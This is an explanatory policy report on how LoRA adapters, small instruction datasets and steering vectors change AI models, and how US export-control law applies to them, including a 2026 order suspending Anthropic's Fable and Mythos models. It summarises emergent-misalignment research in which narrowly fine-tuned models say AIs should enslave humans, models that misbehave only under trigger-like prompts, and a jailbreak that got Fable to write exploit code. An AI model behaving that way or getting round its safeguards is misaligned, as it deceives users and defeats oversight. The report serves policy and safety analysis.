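# Governing adapters, instruction datasets and other small files that change AI models

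## What adapters and instruction datasets are, and what they can change

An adapter is a small file of extra numbers that changes how a large AI model behaves when someone loads the two together. An instruction dataset is a collection of example prompts and answers that developers use to train an existing model further. Both are much smaller than the models they change, often megabytes rather than gigabytes, and anyone with a copy can share it in seconds. Most serve ordinary purposes, such as teaching a chatbot about a company's products or an image generator a drawing style. Some could do harm, and governments that want to stop the harmful ones could try existing policy tools: export controls, licences, criminal bans, removal by hosting sites, and systems that record where a file came from. How well these tools suit adapters and instruction datasets depends on what the files contain, what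 they can do to a model, and how hard they are to recreate.

### Base models, weights and fine-tuning

A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. It computes each prediction through a long series of multiplications by large tables of numbers. These numbers are the model's weights, or parameters, and training sets them. During training, the model predicts a piece of real text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After trillions of these pieces, the weights and the architecture (the plan of which table multiplies what) together make up a working model.

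*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) notes that only a small number of organisations have the computing clusters and the text to train a large model from scratch. Everyone else starts from an existing model, called the base model. Some developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Some of these developers, including OpenAI, also let customers upload a dataset and train the model further on it for them. Researchers often use "base model" only for a model that its developer has not yet trained to hold a conversation. For questions of control, it is more useful to apply the term to any large model that a smaller file modifies, because people modify finished chat models too.

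Fine-tuning is more training of the same kind on a smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning updates every weight and produces a new file as large as the original. Li and colleagues give a rule of thumb of 16 gigabytes of graphics-card memory per billion parameters, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 128 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer has. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs less memory and produces a smaller file, so a hobbyist can fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on a single consumer graphics card.

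### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights sit in rectangular tables, or matrices. One such matrix, W, has d rows and k columns. The layer that uses W takes in a list of k numbers, x, and outputs the product Wx. Full fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where the correction ΔW has as many entries as W. In *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method of that name, Hu, Shen and colleagues guessed that the correction for any one task would have low rank, meaning a much simpler structure than its size suggests.

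The rank of a matrix counts the independent patterns in it. In a matrix of rank 1 every row is a multiple of one single row, so that row and a column of multipliers describe the whole table. A matrix of rank r is a sum of r such tables. It equals a product BA, where B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns. LoRA writes the correction in this form from the start:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

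A starts as random numbers and B as zeros, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as before. Training then adjusts only A and B, leaving W frozen. The constant α sets how strongly the update acts, and dividing it by the rank r keeps the size of the update roughly steady when a developer tries a different rank, as He, Ye and colleagues explain in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026). The adapter is the finished A and B for all the chosen matrices, saved together.

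The program running the model can keep the adapter separate, compute Wx and (α/r)BAx, and add them. Or it can compute W′ once and store it in place of W, which developers call merging. A merged model runs exactly as fast as the original, and subtracting (α/r)BA restores W. Merged models circulate at full size, with no separate adapter file.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, the matrices B and A that adapt it have (4,096 + 4,096) × 8 = 65,536 entries between them. Adapting two such matrices in each of 32 layers takes 64 pairs, or 4,194,304 numbers, which fill about 8 megabytes at two bytes each. A model of this shape has about 6.74 billion weights and fills about 13.5 gigabytes, roughly 1,600 times as much. Over a 50-megabit-per-second connection, the adapter takes a little over a second to send and the model takes about 36 minutes.

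Eight megabytes is towards the low end. An adapter's size grows in proportion to its rank and to the number of matrices adapted, and Li and colleagues report that adapters are often 1% to 2% of the size of the model. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. *LoRAShield* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that adapters for image generators are typically about 100 megabytes, compared with more than 5 gigabytes for the generator. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each adapter for a 200-billion-parameter language model takes up 2 gigabytes, which still fits on a memory stick.

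Low-rank training reduces quality only modestly. Hu and colleagues matched or beat full fine-tuning with it on the tests then in use. In more than 3,000 experiments, He and colleagues found that plain LoRA with well-chosen settings does as well as most newer variants, though they also note that it often falls short of full fine-tuning on complex tasks.

### Instruction datasets and smaller things still

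An instruction dataset is usually a plain text file. Each record holds a prompt and a model answer, which includes the working if the aim is to improve reasoning. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning models trained on anywhere from 1,000 examples to 800,000 or more. A thousand examples of 2,000 words each, at about 12 kilobytes per example, take up about 12 megabytes, which is about the size of a small adapter.

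An adapter works as soon as someone loads it, but only with the model it was made for or a closely related one. An instruction dataset has no effect until someone trains a model on it, but it can be used with almost any base model, including a closed one whose owner sells fine-tuning as a service.

Smaller objects can also change a model. As a model runs, each layer passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. A steering vector is a fixed list of the same length that a program adds to the activations at a chosen layer. If the list has 4,096 numbers, the vector takes up 8 kilobytes. A system prompt is even smaller and needs no mathematics. It is a page or so of written instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's text, and anyone who has read it can retype it.

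### Large gains from few examples

The clearest results on small datasets concern mathematical reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They discarded badly formatted items and any question that either of two existing models could solve. They sampled 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long chains of reasoning. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on this set. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

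The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a 2024 American mathematics competition (AIME), 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH500) and doctoral-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 examples at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| The selected 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
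| The whole pool of 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

The AIME exam has only 30 problems, so the selected thousand beat the random thousand by just four problems and lost to the full pool by one. The seven-problem gain over the untrained model is harder to attribute to luck, and the other two tests also showed gains. Making the model continue when it was about to stop reasoning, a simple change applied at the time of use, raised the AIME score further to 56.7%. Only 53.6% of the answers in the selected thousand were correct by the team's own grading, which suggests that the examples served more to show a way of working than to teach facts.

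*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a model on 817 problems selected from tens of millions of candidates. The model scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH, compared with 6.5% and 59.2% for earlier models fine-tuned on about a hundred times as much data. The lower scores come from those other fine-tuned models, not from LIMO's own starting model, so the comparison exaggerates what the 817 examples did on their own. Current models score higher on both benchmarks, but the size of the gain from so few examples still matters.

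*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a method for training smaller adapters than ordinary LoRA allows. Ordinary LoRA cannot go below rank 1, which is about 3 million numbers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. TinyLoRA takes the strongest components of the base model's matrices, mixes them through fixed random matrices, and trains only the few numbers that set the mix, which all layers can share. Training 13 numbers, stored in 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. With 120 numbers, it reached 95%.

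The team used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training rewards correct final answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples reached only 83% with the same 13 numbers. Llama models responded less well than Qwen models and needed about 500 numbers to reach 85%. The starting score of 76% is uncertain, because another table in the same paper, using a baseline from earlier work, puts the untrained model at 88.2% on the same test. The average over six mathematics tests, most of them harder, is probably a better guide. It was 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 numbers and 55.2% after full fine-tuning. In mathematics, then, 26 bytes produced about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Nobody has shown the same for other subjects. Within the Qwen family, the team found that larger models need smaller updates.

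### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Small datasets can also make a model worse in ways their content does not suggest. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asks for help and the answer is code with an unmentioned security flaw. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. On a set of open-ended questions, scored by another model, 20% of its answers were misaligned (at odds with what people intend), compared with none for the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The team named this effect emergent misalignment.

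The researchers ran control experiments to narrow down the cause. Models trained in the same way on secure code showed nothing similar. Neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user in the example asked for insecure code, say for a class. Since the code was identical, the researchers suggest that the difference comes from the intent the examples imply, which is either to help someone who wants flawed code or to deceive someone who does not.

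Other groups have found the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations, and in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In an independent test reported in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The evidence has limits. Most of the datasets are at least partly machine-written, the rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on how closely a question resembles the training format, and Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may not predict harm in practice. It now seems well established that a narrow dataset can have wide effects, but it is much less clear how much damage such a model would do in use.

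The change can fit in a very small file. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes work by Soligo and colleagues in which nine rank-1 adapters were enough to misalign a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then extracted a single steering vector from that model. Adding the vector to the original model made up to 50% of its answers misaligned, and removing the same direction from the misaligned model made it aligned again. Adding a vector can also improve a model's behavior. In the Llama case above, fine-tuning had lowered the model's score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%, and a vector taken from the original model raised it to 79.4%.

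Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards that a developer has trained into a model.

### Adapters from a written description

Until recently, making an adapter required a dataset and a training run. *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) replaced both with a plain-language description of the task. It introduced a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network, trained to turn such a description into an adapter in a single pass. According to the news site The Decoder, the hypernetwork was trained on 479 tasks and could then produce adapters for tasks not in its training set. The largest version has 55 million parameters, which is tiny for a system of this kind.

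Later generators take in whole documents. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) produces an adapter from a text in under a second, and the model can then answer questions about the text without having it in the prompt. On SQuAD, a reading test, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score the same model gets with the passage in its prompt. *SHINE* (2026) does a similar job with a different design. These early systems made adapters for small models. *Internalizer* (2026) reports adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. With the adapter loaded and the document absent, the model's first guess at each next piece of the document was right 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than without the adapter. The paper presents this as a foundation to build on and does not yet measure what the adapters add in real tasks. According to *vSFT* (2026),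 others have extended the approach to code repositories and to skills for AI agents.

The same paper points out that a generator lets developers store and edit an adapter as ordinary text, which is an advantage for them, and turn it into weights only when they use it. This is awkward for regulators, because a rule about adapter files may then have no file to apply to. They could still try to control the generator, which somebody has to train at some expense and fit to each base model, and the text, which might be a paragraph long. None of this work shows that a generator can supply a dangerous skill on request, and a short description can hardly convey knowledge that neither the generator nor the base model has.

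### Bringing out an ability and adding one

In some of these results, the small file brings out an ability the base model already has, while in others it adds something new. This difference matters a good deal for policy.

The reasoning results seem to come from bringing out what the model already knows. Muennighoff and colleagues suppose that a model meets a great deal of reasoning in its original training and that their thousand examples only activate it. Ye and colleagues hypothesize more generally that the number of examples a model needs depends on how completely it already knows the subject and how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge, rather than on how difficult the task is. The 13-parameter result is hard to explain any other way, because 26 bytes, or 208 bits, is too little to hold a course in mathematics. Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already has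 the knowledge and only the style has to change, perhaps towards longer answers.

The headline results of both *s1* and TinyLoRA rest on Qwen models, and Morris and colleagues cite evidence that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training. If so, part of what fine-tuning brought out was closer to memory than to reasoning. An ability the model already has can still be hard to bring out. When the *s1* team had the model without fine-tuning answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, it still did worse than the fine-tuned model.

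Adapters made from documents can give a model new facts. One test of Doc-to-LoRA hid a random four-digit number in a long stretch of filler, and the adapted model could give the number without seeing the text. The base model cannot have known it. An 8-megabyte adapter could in principle hold the text of several novels, so size alone does little to limit the facts it can add. New skills are harder to add than new facts. Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning and also forgets less, which fits the shortfall on complex tasks. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) takes this result as a sign that low rank helps preserve what the model knew before.

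A dataset can both bring out an ability the model already has and give it new information, and a higher test score does not show which happened. The distinction still matters a great deal for control. If an open-weight model already has the ability, many different small files will bring it out, so suppressing one leaves the others available. Restricting access to a file may help if it contains information that is hard to get elsewhere.

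### Properties that matter for control

The size of these files is a poor guide to their effect, which matters because so many rules about technology work by measuring something. The files above run from 26 bytes to a couple of gigabytes. Thirteen numbers moved a mathematics score by ten points, while many adapters of 100 megabytes only add a drawing style. Copying costs nothing at any of these sizes. A copy is as good as the original, and the person who made the file cannot know how many exist.

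An adapter is useless without its base model. Hu and colleagues note that storing a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 takes 354 gigabytes, nearly all of it for the one shared model. Sites that host image adapters ask uploaders to state which base models each adapter works with, and pairing an adapter with the wrong one gives poor or unpredictable pictures, as Chen and colleagues describe. Every adapter therefore depends on a much larger model with an identifiable developer, whom a rule can bind. This makes the base model a possible point of control, and some researchers are trying to build models that resist modification. The dependence is much less useful for control once the base model's weights are public.

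A user can load several adapters into one image generator and set the strength of each, for instance one for a style and another for lighting. An inspector who checks each file separately can therefore miss what they do together. Jaiswal and colleagues studied a related practice at an unnamed firm, which had more than a thousand adapters in production, hundreds of them sharing a single base model.

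Adapters and datasets are hard to inspect. An adapter is a list of numbers with no readable content, and the practical way to learn what it does is to load it and test the model. People can read a dataset but still miss how it will change a model. The 6,000 coding examples look like ordinary programming help to anyone who does not spot the flaws, and Betley and colleagues got a milder version of the same effect from a dataset of number sequences. Traits can even pass between models through data that look harmless. Tests can also miss harmful behavior. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes models, trained by Dubiński and colleagues, that pass generic tests and misbehave only when a prompt resembles their training context.

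Whether withholding a file achieves anything depends on its remaking cost, the money and work someone without a copy would need to produce an equivalent. Someone who has the thousand selected examples in the *s1* dataset needs about seven hours of chip time to train on them, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) prices at a few tens of dollars. Someone who has only the unselected pool can train on all of it and do about as well, but needs 394 hours, which would cost on the order of a thousand dollars at the same rates. Someone with neither must also gather the questions and pay for a stronger model to write 59,000 solutions. The selected file therefore saves its holder some money and a fair amount of work, but withholding it would not stop a determined group.

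Other files would cost far more to replace. Even the *s1* pool includes 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams in probability, with handwritten solutions, which an outsider could not have produced by renting more chips. A dataset built on years of unpublished laboratory measurements would be an extreme case, because remaking it would mean repeating the experiments. The cost of replacing a file falls when stronger models can write the examples, and falls further when a generator can make the adapter from a description, but it hardly changes when the file depends on unpublished facts about the world.

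## When passing on a file counts as an export under US law

If a file would be costly to remake, a government may want to keep it from leaving the country. In the United States, the main rules for this are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They cover exports of civilian goods, software and technology, including dual-use items, which also have military or other seriously harmful uses. BIS has no rule in force specifically for adapters or instruction datasets, so anyone sending one abroad has to fit it into categories written for blueprints and computer programs. Most exports need no licence. Whether a file needs one depends on what it is, whether it is already public, where it is going and who will use it.

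### What the rules cover

The EAR apply to commodities, software and technology. "Technology" here means only information that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the statute covers information "necessary" for these purposes, while the regulations cover information "required" for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security made explicit in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that other information is outside the EAR.

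An expert can read an instruction dataset and judge whether any answer would help someone make or use a controlled item. Routine customer-service replies, for example, would not. An adapter is harder to classify because a computer loads and runs it like software, but it also stores what the model learned from its training examples, which could include technical information. In January 2025, BIS created control-list entry 4E091, which treated the weights of some closed models as technology, but it no longer enforces that entry.

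The EAR stops applying to software and technology once they are public. The current rule, *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, counts unclassified material as published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website or putting it in a public library is enough. Some encryption software stays controlled even after posting, as do files that a machine can use directly to make a gun.

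The wording on restrictions matters for AI files because many are shared under conditions. BIS does not count copyright as a restriction. But if a site approves each downloader and forbids them to pass a file on, the file probably remains unpublished. An adapter shared this cautiously can therefore remain subject to the EAR, even though posting it for everyone would take it outside the regulations.

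The results of fundamental research are outside the EAR even before publication. BIS defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The 2015 draft mentioned only technology, and BIS added software after 32 commenters objected. A university group that intends to publish its adapter can therefore send it to a partner abroad. The exclusion does not cover controlled material that someone lends to the researchers, so a company cannot remove the controls on a dataset by giving it to a university laboratory.

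If the export rules still apply to the file, the sender checks whether it is on the Commerce Control List. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends mostly on the destination. An unlisted item generally doesn't need one unless it is going to an embargoed destination or a blacklisted recipient, or is meant for a restricted use. Section 744.22, for example, restricts exports for military-intelligence purposes in countries including China and Russia.

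### Exports, releases and deemed exports

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, sending a file out of the United States in any manner is an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States also counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. Broadly, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

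Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives the technology or source code in speech or writing. BIS explained in its 2016 rule that being able to access the material is not enough. For example, a foreign engineer with the password to a folder of controlled drawings has not received them until she opens the folder.

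Under the same rule, sending an encrypted file abroad is not an export if the file is encrypted end to end, the encryption meets a federal standard or is at least as effective, and the sender does not deliberately store the file in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. Anyone who hands over a key or password knowing that it will lead to an unauthorised release needs the same permission as they would to hand over the file itself. If a hacker breaks into a database and copies controlled technology, BIS holds the hacker responsible for the release, not the victim.

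### Why object code is an exception

Programmers write source code, which people can read. Another program translates it into object code, which a computer runs and from which a reader learns very little. Sending either abroad is an export, but of the two, only releasing source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export". Leaving out object code makes sense if the aim is to control knowledge that a foreign engineer could take home, because running a program in an American office does not teach someone how to write it.

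Weights resemble object code in that people cannot read either. If the exception covers weights, an American company could give an adapter to a foreign engineer in the United States without a licence, as long as no copy left the country. If weights are technology, the company would need a licence whenever exporting the adapter to the engineer's home country would require one.

Legal commentary leans towards classifying weights as technology. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them "the actual technology item itself", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats direct access to them as probably a release. This view also has practical support, because an engineer can fine-tune weights or merge them with others without understanding the numbers, whereas a programmer usually needs source code to change a program. Weights are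 as unreadable as object code but nearly as easy to modify as source code, and the wording of the regulations does not settle which property matters more. Datasets do not raise this question, because a foreign colleague can read them.

### The stricter rules for arms

The State Department administers a separate set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other items on the US Munitions List, known as defence articles. The ITAR's counterpart to the EAR's "technology" is "technical data", meaning information needed to design, produce or operate a defence article. Unlike the EAR, the ITAR also controls services directly related to defence articles. Someone who helped a foreign army fine-tune a model to guide missiles could therefore need permission even if they shared no controlled file.

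The ITAR's exclusion for material in the public domain is narrower than the EAR's. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, the ITAR exclusion depends on listed channels such as bookshops, public libraries and university research that is ordinarily published. Information on an open website can be outside the EAR and still not qualify for the ITAR exclusion.

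### An adapter for a closed model

If an engineer at an American AI company e-mails an adapter for one of its closed models to a colleague in Germany, that is an export. Neither exclusion applies, because the file is unpublished and the company keeps it secret for commercial reasons. But no control-list entry in force specifically covers adapters, so the engineer probably needs no licence to send it to Germany. Sending it to a Chinese military-intelligence agency would require a licence.

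The colleague's inability to use the adapter without the closed model does not change this analysis, but the adapter's training data could. If someone used a generator such as Doc-to-LoRA to make the adapter from a controlled manual, the recipient could load it and ask for the manual's contents. It would be odd if converting the manual into numbers removed it from control, but BIS has not said how it would classify such a file.

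Unpublished academic work has raised a similar problem. An official Q&A in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), since replaced, covered an author who wanted to send a doctoral thesis on controlled technology to a colleague overseas. If the thesis was neither publicly available nor the result of fundamental research, the author needed a licence or a licence exception, even to share a small file privately for scholarly purposes.

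The engineer could also leave the adapter on the company's servers and give the colleague an account. If the colleague can download the file, the download is an export. If the colleague can only send questions to the adapted model, BIS has traditionally not treated this as an export. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS took this view of software that customers use remotely.

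### An adapter for an open-weight model

Suppose next that a hobbyist posts an adapter for an open-weight model on a public site, with no limits on copying. The adapter then counts as published, so the EAR doesn't cover it. People in any country can download it and pass it on without asking BIS. This holds even if the hobbyist made it to weaken the model's safeguards, because the exclusion depends on whether a file is publicly available, not on what it does.

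One commenter on the 2016 rule called internet posting a "loophole" because a site could be obscure and the posting brief, and another warned of deliberate abuse. BIS nevertheless confirmed that published technology and software are not subject to the EAR.

### A thousand answers containing controlled information

Suppose someone assembles 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, some of which explain how to make a controlled component. An answer that would be controlled technology in an engineer's report is also controlled technology in a dataset, even if it is the only such answer among the thousand. Whether sending the dataset requires a licence depends on the component and the destination country. If the component is a defence article, the ITAR apply. Showing the answers to a foreign colleague in the same office could be a deemed export.

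These definitions also apply whether a person or an AI model wrote the answers. This matters because developers now use models to write many instruction datasets. *AI Model Outputs* reports a test by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with an expert who had previously made ITAR classifications. The institute asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions, without trying to get around their safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category. The institute did not check the answers by building anything from them, so the test does not show whether they would work.

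A dataset of model replies could contain controlled information even if every source behind it was public. Models learn largely from public text, so what they say has often been published already. But a model can also combine scattered facts into guidance that exists nowhere else, and a reply to one user is not publication to everyone. Deciding whether a dataset contains controlled information requires an expert to examine each reply, often for hours, and nobody is likely to do that for 1,000 prompt-and-reply pairs that cost little to generate.

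The law is less clear about who exports the answers. If an American user collects them and e-mails them abroad, the user is the exporter. If a foreign user gets them directly from an American company's model, *AI Model Outputs* argues that the company is the exporter, because it decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. Civil liability under the EAR is strict, so being tricked would not automatically excuse the company. The paper's reading of the definitions is reasonable, but it fits poorly with BIS's view that using software remotely is not an export, and BIS has issued no guidance to reconcile the two.

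### Posting controlled information without authority

For dual-use technology, it seems the owner of that dataset could escape control by posting it publicly. One commenter on the 2016 rule observed that, as BIS had drafted it, publishing unclassified technology that is subject to the EAR would remove it from the EAR, and BIS confirmed this. The owner needs no licence to publish the file, although sending it privately to a foreign recipient before publication might have required one.

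The position is less certain if a thief or an employee posts the file against the owner's wishes. When another commenter noted that the definition did not seem to deal with this case, BIS agreed and added only that other laws and regulations cover it. These presumably include laws on trade secrets, computer crime and theft. The person who took the file may also have broken the EAR earlier, for instance by using a stolen password to transfer it abroad. None of this makes later copies subject to the EAR again. The definition depends on whether the public has access to the material, not on who provided it, so a stranger who downloads the file has probably received published information.

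The exclusion never applies to classified information. In 2015 the State Department also proposed a stricter rule for arms, under which technical data would not enter the public domain if someone released it without official authorisation. BIS received thirty comments against the proposal, though it had no power to change it, and the State Department put off its new definition to a later rule. Anyone who posts arms data therefore takes a greater legal risk than someone who posts dual-use technology.

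### The order against Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the US government used the EAR against two AI models. The AI company Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

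The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official quoted by Axios said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

On June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these letters to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. It can send them privately and with immediate effect, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes how BIS has often used them to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular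 customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was far broader. It required a licence for transfers "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone that night. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that other public models could find the same flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

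On June 23 an American customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in federal court in Washington. The company had built its platform on Fable and had employees in Canada. It asked the court to set the order aside, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers under the statute.

The government withdrew the order in stages. A second letter, on June 26, let named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman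 (2026), who saw the June 30 letter, reported that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Legion dropped its suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. No court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

### Whether access to a model is an export

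The main legal objection is that using a model does not transfer it. A user who sends a question to Anthropic's servers receives an answer but never sees the weights or source code. Under BIS's rule, something counts as a release only if it reveals technology, and BIS's advisory opinions treat remote use of software as outside the EAR. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access. As Rozenshtein argues, the House would have had little need to pass it if BIS already had that power.

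The grounds Lutnick cited also fit the order poorly. One was section 744.22, on military-intelligence uses in particular countries, but the order covered every foreign person, including a Canadian legal assistant. The other was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The definition of technology also seems to require a controlled item that the models would help someone make or use, and the letter did not identify one. The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that the publication exclusion might also protect Anthropic, but that argument looks weaker because selling a model's answers does not publish the model.

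The government's best argument starts from the power over emerging technologies, which Congress presumably created for dangers that appear before BIS has written a control-list entry. Anthropic itself said Mythos could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable ran on the same underlying model, and only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. A report of a jailbreak therefore gave officials reason to act before they knew how serious it was. A foreign intelligence service could benefit from the model through a chat window without holding the weights, and could use the answers to distil its own model. Mayer Brown criticises the order's reach but accepts that public evidence of the models' abilities gave the concern about foreign military intelligence a factual basis.

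Rozenshtein also suggests that some answers could themselves count as technology if they contain information needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools. That would avoid the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But this argument supports controlling particular answers to particular recipients, and the order named neither. The distillation argument has a similar weakness. BIS does not treat handing over object code as a deemed export merely because an expert could, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

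The evidence of danger was also thin. Every other model Anthropic tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce Fable's demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the open letter from security experts supports the same conclusion. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. On balance, the government had a respectable case for wanting an emergency power over access to such models, but a much weaker case that existing law already gave it that power.

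### Letters to companies and copies in strangers' hands

The order stopped access within hours because Commerce knew that Anthropic controlled the models and could threaten it with penalties, and Anthropic could turn the models off at its own servers. An order like this would also stop every adapter that runs on a closed model. Kessler told Congress that other companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the government's voluntary scheme for testing new models. Even a legally doubtful letter can be effective when the recipient has a business to protect and would rather negotiate than wait for a court.

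BIS cannot inform someone who downloaded an adapter under a false name, however, because it cannot identify them. Nor can anyone switch off the copy on that person's computer. The power in section 744.22 is also limited to items subject to the EAR, and a published adapter is not one. BIS could still send a letter to a company or laboratory that holds an unpublished file, but it could not require a license for the file once it is public.

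The order also did not cover foreign alternatives. The day after it was issued, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone could download and run. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026) presents this as a response to the order. The order is very unlikely to have caused the release, since a model takes months to train, though it gave Z.ai a good reason to advertise that people in any country could use its model. An "is informed" letter to Anthropic did not stop people from downloading GLM-5.2 or making adapters for it.

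## Why thresholds on computing power and data miss small files

The Commerce Department could stop Fable with a letter because one company held the model. A general rule has to define in advance which models or files it covers, and lawmakers have mostly done this by the amount of computing used in training. A developer knows that figure before training starts, and an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. A computing threshold also separates the few companies that train the largest models from everyone else, but it misses small files, because making an adapter takes very little computing and writing an instruction dataset by hand takes none.

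### How much computing fine-tuning takes

Engineers count computing in operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. A standard estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens the model reads in training. A token is a piece of text, about three quarters of an English word. For each token, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight.

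Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning it on 3 million tokens, roughly a thousand long worked examples, takes about 1.3 × 10^18, or two ten-millionths as many. LoRA takes about a third less than that because it doesn't calculate adjustments for the frozen weights. Developers often run through the examples several times, but five passes still take only about one millionth of the operations used in the original training.

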